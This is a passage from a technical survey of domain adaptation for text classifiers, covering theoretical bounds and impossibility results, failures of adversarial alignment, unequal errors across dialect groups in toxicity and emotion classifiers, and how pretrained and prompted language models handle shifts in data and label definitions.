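D_Y is the distance between the source and target class shares, and D_Z is the distance between their representations. The bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. For class shares of 50% and 90% with perfect alignment, the bound is only about 0.07, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the tightest possible. The bound also covers networks with separate feature extractors for source and target, so using separate extractors doesn't avoid the problem.

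They then trained adversarial networks on three datasets of digit images that differ in how often each digit appears. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern, though other faults in the alignment could also produce it. A developer without target labels can't see when target accuracy peaks and so doesn't know when to stop training.

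### A failure on satellite images

Cai and colleagues examined whether something similar happens in a realistic application, classifying land use from satellite images. The source images were from before 2013, the target images were from 2016 or later, and the two sets had different mixes of world regions. Adversarial training was no more accurate on the target images than ordinary training.

To find out why, they used their method for splitting lost accuracy into a part due to shifted inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels, treating each network's last hidden layer as the inputs. In the ordinary network, most of the lost accuracy came from shifted features. Adversarial training reduced that part, as intended, but the part due to a changed relation between features and labels was much larger than in the ordinary network, which cancelled the benefit.

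The result is consistent with a representation that gives similar features to source and target images that show different kinds of land use. It doesn't mean that the correct label for any image had changed. Cai and colleagues conclude that requiring source and target features to be indistinguishable may have been the wrong assumption for these images.

### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David and colleagues asked whether a better algorithm could avoid these failures while still using only source labels and unlabelled target inputs. They examined which of three assumptions (covariate shift, a small distance between the domains, and a small λ) are enough to guarantee a target error close to the best that the class of classifiers allows.

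| Assumptions that hold | Is success guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small distance | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Small distance and small λ | Yes |

The two negative results hold for every algorithm. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), under either pair of assumptions, the target error can exceed one half with probability above one half.

For the first row, Ben-David and colleagues give an example with alternating points on a line, which can be restated with reviews. Suppose every source review has an odd number of words and is negative, every target review has an even number and is positive, and the classifier can only apply a cut-off to length. Covariate shift holds, because no length has different labels in source and target. The distance is small, because any range of lengths contains nearly the same share of source and target reviews.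 But the best cut-off for the source data classifies every review as negative, so it is wrong about essentially every target review. No cut-off works in both domains, so λ is close to 1.

The example has no overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving each missing input a tiny probability wouldn't change the outcome, because the training sample would still be unlikely to contain those inputs.

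The second row fails for a different reason. Suppose a classifier with the right weights for "lovely" and "leaking" would do well on both book and kitchen reviews, so λ is small. The book reviews never mention "leaking", so a classifier with the wrong sign for that word fits the source labels equally well, and those labels give no basis for choosing between the two.

The theorems are about worst-case guarantees. Methods such as structural correspondence learning often help in practice because real reviews have additional structure, such as words of praise that tend to occur together. But each of these methods assumes that this structure exists, and the covariate shift assumption can't replace that one.

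### Aligning within classes and reweighting

When class proportions differ between source and target, one option is to align each class separately. Positive source reviews are matched with positive target reviews, and likewise for negative reviews, but the proportions can still differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes aligning the overall distributions as fundamentally flawed in this setting. It instead assumes generalized label shift, which requires only that the representation's distribution within each class be the same in source and target. Ordinary label shift requires this of the original inputs.

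Reweighted alignment has the same goal but changes the source proportions first. In the example where 50% of source reviews and 90% of target reviews are positive, weighting positive source reviews by 1.8 and negative ones by 0.2 raises the positive share in the source to 90%. Perfect alignment with the weighted source then no longer forces errors. Black-box shift estimation can estimate the weights without target labels if its assumptions hold.

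Neither reply solves the problem of reversed labels. Aligning within classes requires knowing the class of each target review, and without labels a method must rely on its own predictions. If the classifier mistakes "small room" for praise, class-by-class alignment matches those hotel reviews with positive phone reviews and reinforces the mistake. Reweighting makes no difference in that example because half the reviews in each domain are positive, so every weight equals 1.

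### Measuring covariate and concept shift together

Zhao and colleagues also proposed an upper bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. This makes the role of concept shift explicit, but the difference is undefined for inputs that occur in only one domain.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid this with the pairing of source and target inputs described earlier, chosen to make the total distance between paired inputs as small as possible. (A small extra term ensures that there is only one best pairing.) The revised version of 2026 by Chen and Xia gives the bound as

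target loss ≤ source loss + L_h · L′ · (covariate shift) + L · (concept shift)

Covariate shift is the average distance between paired inputs, plus the small extra term. Concept shift is the average difference between the paired inputs' label distributions. L_h limits how fast the classifier's output changes with the input. L′ limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and L limits how fast it changes with the label.

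Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the label, so L and L′ both equal 1. Suppose also that the source loss is 0.10, the output changes by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, the covariate shift is 2 units, and the concept shift is 0.08. The target loss is then at most 0.10 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.08 = 0.28.

Unlike the bound in *TRACE*, this bound includes the last term, so it still holds for a classifier that labels every review positive. It also applies to learned representations. In the example with phones and rooms, a representation that keeps only "small" and "large" has a covariate shift of 0 and a concept shift of 1.

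Estimating the concept shift requires labels from the target, so the bound doesn't get around the impossibility theorems. The estimate can also be too high when labels are partly random. If identically worded reviews are positive 70% of the time in both domains, a source label and a target label differ in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs, even though there is no concept shift.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on three tasks:

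- They trained a model on 60 families of enzymes and used it to predict the heat stability of 120 others. The estimated bound followed the test error closely, and most of the difficulty came from concept shift.
- On digit images with misleading colours, two methods that align features had smaller bounds and lower errors than ordinary training.
- On pictures in different styles, such as photographs and drawings, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

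### Gains over ordinary training

Alignment helped on the coloured digits, but that is an artificial task with a single misleading feature. Results on more realistic benchmarks are less favourable. Cai and colleagues cite tests by Sagawa and others, on the same satellite images, in which adaptation methods did not meaningfully improve on ordinary training.

Published gains can also depend on how researchers choose the final model. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that the methods in its comparison all used target labels to find and report their best target accuracy. Suppose 20 training runs differ only by chance, and their target accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best run will be about 3.7 points above the average, a gain that a developer without target labels couldn't reproduce. In the digit experiments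 by Zhao and colleagues, stopping training when target accuracy peaked would have hidden the later decline.

The 2025 method selects its model without target labels. Even so, its reported average accuracy on wildlife photographs from different camera locations is 12.4% higher than that of the best competing method. This suggests that large gains remain possible on some tasks, but the comparison is with other adaptation methods, so it doesn't directly measure the gain over ordinary training.

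A developer can check whether alignment improves accuracy on a particular target by labelling some of its reviews and comparing the aligned classifier with an ordinary one. If the two disagree on 10% of reviews, about 150 labels are enough to put a 5-point difference in accuracy roughly two standard errors from zero. Confirming a gain of 0.2 points, the average on the original Amazon features, would take about 48,000 labels even if the classifiers disagreed on only 5% of reviews.

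## When the errors fall unequally on groups of people

Suppose a majority group of customers writes 90% of a shop's reviews and a minority group writes the other 10%. A sentiment classifier mislabels 8% of the majority's reviews and 30% of the minority's. Its overall error is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%, close to the majority's rate. If an update lowered the majority's error to 6% and raised the minority's to 40%, the overall error would fall to 9.4%, and a developer who tracks only overall error would adopt the update.

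Each kind of mismatch can produce such a gap. Under covariate shift, the gap can arise because the group is rare in the source data. In the earlier example with four phrases, the source-trained rule labelled every "not bad" review negative because the phrase was rare. If one group of customers habitually praises by understatement, nearly all of those errors fall on that group.

Under feature-space mismatch, the group uses words or spellings that the source data lacks. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) report that the toxicity classifier Detoxify scores "I can't forget you" at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores the respelling "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76. VADER, a sentiment tool based on a word list, gives both versions a neutral score of 0. Some dialect text never reaches a classifier. *Racial Bias in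 Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) notes that common language identifiers are more likely to mistake African American English for a foreign language, so a developer who uses one to select English reviews may discard those written in African American English.

Concept shift occurs when an expression is friendly within a group but outsiders label it as hostile. "You're a fool" is often banter among African Americans, but White readers may take it as an insult.

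Label shift can cause unequal errors even when every group words its reviews the same way. If a classifier has the same recognition rates in every group, a larger share of its "negative" predictions will be wrong in groups whose reviews are mostly positive.

### African American English in toxicity and emotion classifiers

Most of the evidence about dialect concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many but not all African Americans use, as do some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained two toxicity classifiers, each on a different collection of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The false-positive columns show how often the classifiers labelled a tweet "offensive" or "abusive" when the crowdworkers had given it a different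 label.

| Dialect of the tweet | Accuracy, 24,783 tweets | False "offensive" | Accuracy, 99,996 tweets | False "abusive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 94.3% | 46.3% | 81.4% | 26.0% |
| White-aligned English | 87.5% | 9.0% | 82.7% | 4.5% |

On the smaller collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English even though its false-positive rate there was five times as high, because annotators had labelled nearly all of those tweets offensive. Only 5.7% of the predictions were errors of any kind, and the false-positive rate was 46.3%, so at most 5.7/46.3 ≈ 12% of the tweets can have had another label. Comparing accuracy between groups would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

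Sap and colleagues then applied the classifiers to other tweets. The one trained on the smaller collection rated tweets in African American English 39% likely to be offensive on average, compared with 19% for White-aligned tweets. Among users who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20% for African Americans and 13.5% for White users. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the differences indicate bias only if, as Sap and colleagues assume, neither group's tweets are more toxic on average.

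A further experiment traced part of the problem to the labels. Crowdworkers, three quarters of them White, judged whether tweets could offend anyone. They answered yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English, compared with 33.1% for other workers whose instructions mentioned the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, though it doesn't establish which judgements were right.

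Resende and colleagues compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube reviews and interviews. Most of the tools scored text with more African American expressions as more toxic or more negative, even after the researchers adjusted for grammar and word type. The effect was weaker in the interviews. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, one of the Detoxify models, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of standard American English.

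*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English, the study used only labels from African American annotators who speak the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, falsely detected anger in 25% of tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. The language model GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but it made them 2.8 times as often on tweets with many dialect features and missed joy in those tweets four times as often. Only three annotators spoke the dialect, while all twelve labelled the other tweets, so the labelling procedure may account for some of the difference.

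In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems based on language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). Each post contained one of three slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed, and at least five members of the relevant community had labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. Cohen's kappa between the systems' judgments and the community's majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the slur reclaimed in Black communities, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04.

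Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved F1 for four systems and lowered it for two. The F1 of ShieldGemma, a moderation model, rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because it became less likely to flag any post, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. The systems tested, which include GPT-4o and Gemma 2, are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so newer models may do better.

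### Moral sentiment on Twitter and Reddit

An average over labels can mislead as much as an average over people. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, Naranbat, Ziabari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models to recognize whether a post expresses care, fairness, loyalty, authority or no moral concern. The table gives F1 scores for one of them, DistilBERT. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all five labels.

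| Trained on | Tested on | Micro-F1 | Care | Authority | Non-moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Twitter | 0.772 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Twitter | Reddit | 0.623 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Reddit | Reddit | 0.687 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Reddit | Twitter | 0.672 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Micro-F1 fell by 0.149 when the model trained on Twitter was tested on Reddit, but by only 0.015 in the other direction. Naranbat and colleagues suggest that a model learns more general cues from Reddit's longer and more varied discussions. But the two test sets also differ in difficulty. Compared with a model trained on the target platform, the loss is 0.064 from Twitter to Reddit and 0.100 from Reddit to Twitter, so the asymmetry reverses.

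On Reddit, the Twitter model found only 4% of the posts about care and 1% of those about authority, but it recognized 98% of the non-moral ones. It seems to have labelled almost everything non-moral, which lowers micro-F1 only slightly because that label is by far the most common. This comparison is between platforms rather than groups of people, but the same thing could happen to any group whose posts mostly carry the rarer labels.

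### Why fairness on the source may not carry over

A developer might find and remove such gaps in the source data and expect the model to be fair on the target data too. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, explain when that expectation is justified for a fixed classifier.

| Measure | What it compares between groups | What has to stay the same | A shift it survives |
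|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of reviews labelled positive | The distribution of inputs within each group | The groups' sizes change |
| Equalized odds | The error rates on positive and on negative reviews | The distribution of inputs within each group and class | A group's share of positive reviews changes |

Suppose two groups each write 50% positive reviews in the source data, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative reviews from both groups. It labels 55% of each group's reviews positive, so the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap are both zero. If the share of positive reviews rises to 90% in one group, the classifier labels 83% of that group's reviews positive. The demographic parity gap is then 28 points, while the equalized odds gap is still zero.

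Schrouff and colleagues note that under covariate shift, where P(Y|X) stays the same, a fixed classifier's error rate on any given input also stays the same. A group's average error can still rise if the group writes more of the reviews that are hard to classify. Under concept shift, demographic parity still holds as long as each group's inputs stay the same, because a fixed classifier labels the same share of them positive. Equalized odds may not hold, because the error rates can change.

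Real shifts often break several conditions at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognize skin conditions on cases from two US states and applied it to cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05% to 12.86%. Patients' ages, how often each skin condition occurred within an age group, and the images themselves all differed between the two sets of cases.

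In a second application, a model predicted which patients in general intensive care units would stay longer than three days. Adjusting its predictions to equalize the odds across age groups reduced the accuracy gap on the source from 7% to 0.8%. On patients in specialized heart units, the same adjustment widened the accuracy gap to 11.4% and raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16. According to Schrouff and colleagues, the cases where a correction made on the source provably carries over are mostly those where only the sizes of the groups change. Their tests for what changed depend on an assumed causal graph, and with little data they may fail to detect an important change.

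### Does a fine-tuned model inherit its bias?

A pretrained model may associate a dialect with anger before fine-tuning. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) tested whether such associations carry over to fine-tuned classifiers on two tasks known for biased results. The fine-tuning data accounted for most of the variation in bias, and reducing bias in the pretrained model before fine-tuning made little difference. But changing the associations in the fine-tuning data affected the results only when the model had no pretraining, which suggests that pretrained associations are hard to overwrite.

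*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) supports inheritance more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model to be less biased on one task, then fine-tuned it on another task without any bias correction, and the reduction in bias carried over.

Dorn and colleagues also tested Latimer, a GPT model fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. It falsely detected anger 2.6 times as often in dialect-heavy tweets as in others, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. They count this as progress, but most of the disparity remained. Bias can also enter through reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer and then use to train language models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that such models were on average about 4% less accurate for African American English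 than for mainstream English.

The findings may be compatible. If the fine-tuning data contain many hostile labels for a dialect word, the classifier will learn them regardless of the pretrained model. If the word is missing from those data, the prediction depends on pretraining. None of these experiments tested that explanation.

### Measuring and reducing the gap

The first remedy is to measure errors separately for each group on labelled target data. With about 450 reviews from each group, a gap between error rates of 8% and 12% is two standard errors from zero. If a group writes 1% of the reviews, it takes a random sample of about 45,000 to get that many, so small groups need a separate sample. Group members should also label the reviews containing expressions that have a different meaning within their group.

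Comparisons between groups need to count both false positives and false negatives. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if one reports only false positives. A system that never flags anything in a language has no false positives there, but it misses every harmful message and leaves speakers of that language unprotected. More capable systems were better at telling harmful from harmless messages in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi, so the gap between languages grew.

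Reweighting by group gives a rare group more influence in training. To make a tenth of the reviews count as much as the other nine tenths, the developer would weight them by 5 and the rest by 0.56. By the usual formula, 1,000 reviews then have an effective sample size of 360. Reweighting can help if the group is merely rare, but if outsiders have labelled its friendly expressions as hostile, larger weights make the classifier fit those wrong labels more closely.

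Training for the worst-off group instead minimizes the highest error rate of any group. A common version, group distributionally robust optimization, repeats three steps:

1. Compute each group's average loss.
2. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η · loss), where η sets the speed of adjustment, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the classifier to reduce the weighted loss.

If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.30 and 0.08, setting η = 1 raises the worse-off group's weight from 50% to 55%. The next table compares three possible classifiers.

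| Classifier | Error, nine tenths | Error, one tenth | Overall error | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 30% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| B | 11% | 18% | 11.7% | 14.5% |
| C | 16% | 17% | 16.1% | 16.5% |

Ordinary training selects A, equal group weights select B, and worst-group training selects C. Moving from B to C reduces the smaller group's error by 1 point and raises everyone else's by 5. The trade-off is worse when a group's reviews are inherently ambiguous, because worst-group training keeps increasing that group's weight but cannot lower its error. A large network that fits every training label has almost no loss in any group, so group weights, like importance weights, have little effect on it. The worst-off group in the source may also differ from the worst-off group in the target.

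### When nobody has recorded the groups

When customers' group membership is unknown, an overall error of 10.2% could mean that a tenth of them have every review mislabelled. Researchers often use a proxy for group membership. Dorn and colleagues score tweets by their density of dialect features, which had a correlation of 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the author's neighbourhood. But Sap and colleagues' dialect estimate had a correlation of only 0.21 with users' self-reported race, so dialect can be a poor proxy for race.

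Errors in a proxy for group membership usually make the gap in error rates between groups look smaller. Suppose the true error rate is 30% on reviews by a tenth of the customers and 8% on reviews by the rest. The proxy marks half of the smaller group's reviews and an equal number from the larger group. The error rate is then 19% on the marked reviews and about 9% on the others, so a gap of 22 points appears to be about 10.

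Singh and colleagues search the features for badly affected subgroups. This doesn't require data on which group each person belongs to, but it can miss people whom the features don't distinguish. Developers can also train on the 10% of examples with the highest loss, regardless of who wrote them, although mislabelled reviews tend to be among those examples too.

The most direct solution is to ask a sample of customers which groups they belong to and label their reviews. One of Sap and colleagues' datasets came from such a survey of 4,132 Twitter users, 374 of them African American. But people who answer may write differently from those who refuse, and even a survey of that size includes very few members of smaller groups.

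## Pretrained language models: which mismatches remain

A pretrained language model learns from a very large amount of text before a developer trains it on labelled reviews. BERT learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia by predicting hidden words and word pieces, about 15% of the total, from the rest of the text. Knowing which faults kettles have helps to fill the gap in "the kettle started ___ after a week". A denoising autoencoder is trained similarly, on a much smaller collection of reviews.

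BERT has already seen "leaking" alongside other faults during pretraining, so when a developer then trains it on book reviews, it can often recognize a complaint about a leaking kettle even if no book review contains the word. Pretraining thus removes much of the feature-space mismatch and many gaps in overlap. But it doesn't determine whether a shop counts three-star reviews as positive or how many of its customers complain, and the labelled reviews used for further training can still differ from the target.

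Developers can use such a model in three ways, and each deals with a different mismatch.

| Use | Data needed | What it can correct | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the source | Labelled source reviews | Words missing from the source, through pretraining | The model learns the source's label definition and class shares |
| Continue pretraining on the target, then fine-tune | Unlabelled target reviews and labelled source reviews | Unusual wording in the target | The labels still come from the source |
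| Prompt with a written definition | The definition | A label definition that differs from the source's | The model may misread the definition or favour one label |

### From 79% to 92% on the Amazon benchmark

Ruder and Plank (2018), in *Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift*, reached an average accuracy of 79.15% on the Amazon benchmark without a pretrained language model. Their method, multi-task tri-training, gives one network three output layers and first trains them on the source data. If two layers agree on the label of an unlabelled target review, the third is trained on that review with that label. The final prediction is the majority vote of the three layers. The same kind of network trained only on the source data reached 76.14%.

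Tri-training can't correct a mistake that all three layers share, such as treating "small" as praise in a hotel review. Accuracy estimates based on agreement have the same limitation.

Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021), in *UDALM*, raised the average to 91.74% with BERT. They first continued its gap-filling training on unlabelled target reviews. They then fine-tuned it on labelled source reviews while the gap filling continued, minimizing

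λ · (sentiment loss on source reviews) + (1 − λ) · (gap-filling loss on target reviews)

where λ is the share of source reviews in each batch. With 4 source reviews for every 32 target reviews, λ is 1/9. Continuing the gap filling keeps the model from specializing too much in the source.

| Training of BERT | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the source | 89.93% |
| Continued pretraining, then domain-adversarial training | 87.68% |
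| Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning on the source | 90.78% |
| UDALM | 91.74% |

Without any adaptation, BERT was 13.8 points more accurate than Ruder and Plank's source-trained network, and UDALM added another 1.8, so most of the progress since 2018 came from pretraining. The comparison is inexact because Ruder and Plank describe three-star reviews as negative, while Karouzos and colleagues exclude them.

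Adversarial training made the domains harder to tell apart but lowered accuracy. UDALM had the lowest target error, although the domains remained about as easy to tell apart, as measured by proxy A-distance, as they were after ordinary fine-tuning. UDALM's combined loss can also be used to decide when to stop training without target labels. Stopping when it was lowest gave 91.74% accuracy, compared with 91.30% when stopping at the lowest source loss.

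### Targets further from the source

Later results confirm that adaptation helps little when the target is familiar. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) keeps a pretrained model's parameters fixed and trains a classifier on its representations. On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, macro F1 was already between 0.85 and 0.91 without adaptation, and adaptation made almost no difference. On Financial PhraseBank, a set of financial news sentences, adaptation raised macro F1 by up to 32.8 points. That test set has only 93 examples, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gain that large.

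Adaptation doesn't always help with a distant target. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare (2026) tested a method that penalizes a model for relying on words specific to the source. On the tweets of Sentiment140, the hardest target, this method left a gap of 0.244 between source and target performance. Four other methods, including domain-adversarial training, left gaps between 0.238 and 0.264.

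*BanglaSentNet* (2025) reports losses of 12.7% to 23.2% when a classifier for Bangla reviews is used in other domains without retraining. The loss was smallest for book reviews and was 18.3% for social media posts. In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis* (2026), classifiers for Marathi text also did worse outside their training domain. Training on two domains made performance more even across domains, while adding a third helped less. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that large language models reach 97–98% accuracy on movie-review benchmarks, but that models trained on a single source often fail on other platforms.

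Continued pretraining can also help larger models. In *RoIt-XMASA*, Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026) introduced a dataset of Romanian and Italian book, movie and music reviews for predicting whether a review has one, two, four or five stars. They trained several language models on 202,141 unlabelled reviews, then prompted them with a few labelled examples. The average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 58.43% to 60.15%. Qwen3-8B improved the most, from 55.11% to 60.78% on Romanian reviews.

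Labelled examples improved Llama's F1 more than unlabelled text did. Adding five of them to the prompt raised it from 50.96% to 58.43%, perhaps because they showed how reviewers distinguish one star from two. But examples raised the F1 of the Mistral and DeepSeek models by less than one point.

The best result, 66.23%, came from XLM-R, a smaller multilingual model, fine-tuned with adversarial training against both language and product type. Without adversarial training, it scored 61.59%. The dataset has labelled training reviews for every language and product type, so this result isn't evidence that alignment helps when the target has no labels, and it doesn't contradict Karouzos and colleagues' finding. The gain was 5.2 points for Italian but 2.0 for Romanian, which widened the gap between the languages from 5.3 to 8.5 points.

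### Fine-tuning on another emotion dataset

A model that knows a dataset's vocabulary can still mispredict its labels if they follow different conventions from those it learned. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten datasets in five languages, with models that labeled each text as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Two of the models, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, are encoders, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier. Both had been trained to recognize emotions before the study. The researchers fine-tuned each encoder on one dataset at a time and tested it on all ten. They compared the results with those of zero-shot systems, which received only a question and short descriptions of the four emotions.

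The table gives macro F1. XLM-EMO's results cover only eight datasets, because its original training data included the other two.

| Encoder | Fine-tuned on the target dataset | Fine-tuned on another dataset | Public version as it is | Jev, zero-shot, on the same datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai | 0.717 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.708 |
| XLM-EMO | 0.690 | 0.596 | 0.616 | 0.679 |

Outside their training dataset, the encoders tabularisai and XLM-EMO lost 16.3 and 9.5 points, respectively. Under this shift, the three leading zero-shot systems, Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna, beat tabularisai by 15.3 to 15.5 points and XLM-EMO by 8.3 to 8.6. Strands Decider 2B, a much smaller zero-shot model, beat tabularisai by 11.5 points and XLM-EMO by 3.7. The advantage over XLM-EMO may not extend to other data. The study's 95% prediction interval for Jev's lead over XLM-EMO on a new dataset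 runs from −13 to +29 points.

XLM-EMO showed negative transfer, meaning that it did better without the source labels. Fine-tuning it on another dataset lowered its average from 0.616 to 0.596, a loss of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1), and made it worse on seven of the eight test sets. The same procedure improved tabularisai by 2.8 points. Piccolo and colleagues note that the new training may have overwritten some of what XLM-EMO had learned from real emotion data in 19 languages, while tabularisai had learned from synthetic texts. The study tested only one encoder of each kind, so it can't establish that this difference explains the results.

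The best source for a test set was often the same collection in another language, which suggests that shared annotation practices matter more than a shared language. Even when the researchers used the test results to pick the best source for each target, Jev still led by an average of 7.1 points over tabularisai and 4.8 over XLM-EMO.

The encoders' confidence also transferred poorly. Their calibration error was about 0.13 on the source dataset and 0.20 to 0.23 on the target datasets. Rescaling their confidence with target labels reduced the error on the target datasets to 0.06, but rescaling with source labels reduced it only to between 0.10 and 0.12.

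### Conventions that a prompt leaves out

The leading zero-shot systems were about one point worse on average than encoders fine-tuned on the target dataset, though the data don't rule out a gap of 4 to 5 points. Results varied widely between datasets. The zero-shot systems were 13 to 16 points better on BRIGHTER, which had only 1,388 training texts, and 17 to 22 points worse on GoEmotions, which had 24,802.

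The label "joy" may explain part of the loss on GoEmotions. In this study it combines many finer labels for positive emotions, so it covers more than the everyday word. Of 2,034 texts labelled "joy", Jev assigned 306 to anger and 169 to sadness, compared with 126 and 40 for the encoder trained on GoEmotions. An encoder can learn this convention from thousands of labels, but a developer has to know it already to include it in a prompt. GoEmotions also has by far the most training data, which could explain the loss too, and a single large dataset can't separate the two explanations.

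Sentiment classification has a similar problem with neutral reviews. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) compared fine-tuned and prompted models on 1,274 Turkish product reviews. BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, was fine-tuned on other reviews from the same collection, so its training labels matched the target's.

| | BERTurk, fine-tuned | Qwen3 32B, prompted |
|---|---|---|
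| Accuracy, three classes | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Accuracy without the neutral reviews | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Neutral reviews recognized | 60.8% | 31.2% |

Almost all of the difference between BERTurk and the prompted models comes from the neutral class. One review that the annotators labelled neutral advises buyers to choose a larger size because the fit is tight, and calls the quality average. Another reader might reasonably call that a mild complaint. BERTurk could learn how these annotators used the neutral label because it was fine-tuned on their labels, unlike the prompted models.

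The models' predictions were biased. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 70.1% of the neutral reviews positive. It labelled only 6.0% of all reviews neutral, although the true share was 22.6%. A shop that counted the model's labels would therefore conclude that few customers have mixed feelings.

The two studies are compatible. In both, labels from the target dataset were on average at least as useful as a prompt, and Piccolo and colleagues' large losses came from labels from another dataset. Karakaş and Şimşek prompted only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might narrow the gap on Turkish reviews.

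### When the model prefers one label

A prompted model can rank reviews well and still use the wrong cut-off. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin, which is the log-probability a model gives to the answer "positive" minus the log-probability it gives to "negative". Normally, a margin above zero means "positive". They left the model unchanged and trained a logistic regression on the margin, which amounts to choosing a better cut-off. On SST-2, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 80.96% to 91.34%.

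They then applied corrections learned from SST-2 or TweetEval, a set of tweets, to 20,000 Amazon reviews. Without any correction, two versions of Qwen2.5 were 92.1% to 94.7% accurate. Adjusting the cut-off improved the larger version's accuracy by 1.1 to 1.7 points and didn't help the smaller one. A correction that also used the model's internal representations of emotions improved accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points in all four combinations of model and source.

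There was therefore little error left on Amazon reviews to correct with labels from movie reviews or tweets. But the data used to train the correction and the Amazon sample were both half positive and half negative, so the experiment didn't test a change in the proportion of positive reviews. If 90% of a shop's reviews were positive, a cut-off chosen on balanced data would be too strict about classifying reviews as positive.

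The wording of the prompt can also shift the labels. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on SST-2 ranged from 79.2% to 87.8% across four versions of the same question. In Piccolo and colleagues' tests, the leading zero-shot systems' scores varied by only about one point between versions. The score of a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, varied by 7.3 points, and the model chose the first emotion listed 10.6 percentage points too often. Listing "positive" first could therefore inflate a small model's estimate of satisfaction.

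### Does the model follow the definition?

A written definition can correct concept shift only if the model uses it. Researchers test this by swapping the labels' definitions, for example by telling the model to answer "negative" if the reviewer recommends the product. The model's answers reverse if it follows the definitions rather than the labels' usual meanings.

*Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) reports that models with ordinary instruction training scored about 0.77 with the usual definitions, which hid their reliance on label names. A version trained on swapped definitions scored 0.780 with the usual definitions and 0.784 with swapped ones. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) finds that definitions affect some models more than others, and that models depend on them more in specialized domains. "Positive" is one of the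 most familiar label names, so a definition that departs from its usual meaning may have less effect than a developer expects.

Training can improve this. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on short exercises, each containing a definition of a label, term or rule and a question that can be answered only by using that definition. When the researchers replaced the class names in other datasets with made-up symbols, this model was 3.7 to 17.6 points more accurate than one trained on the original documents.

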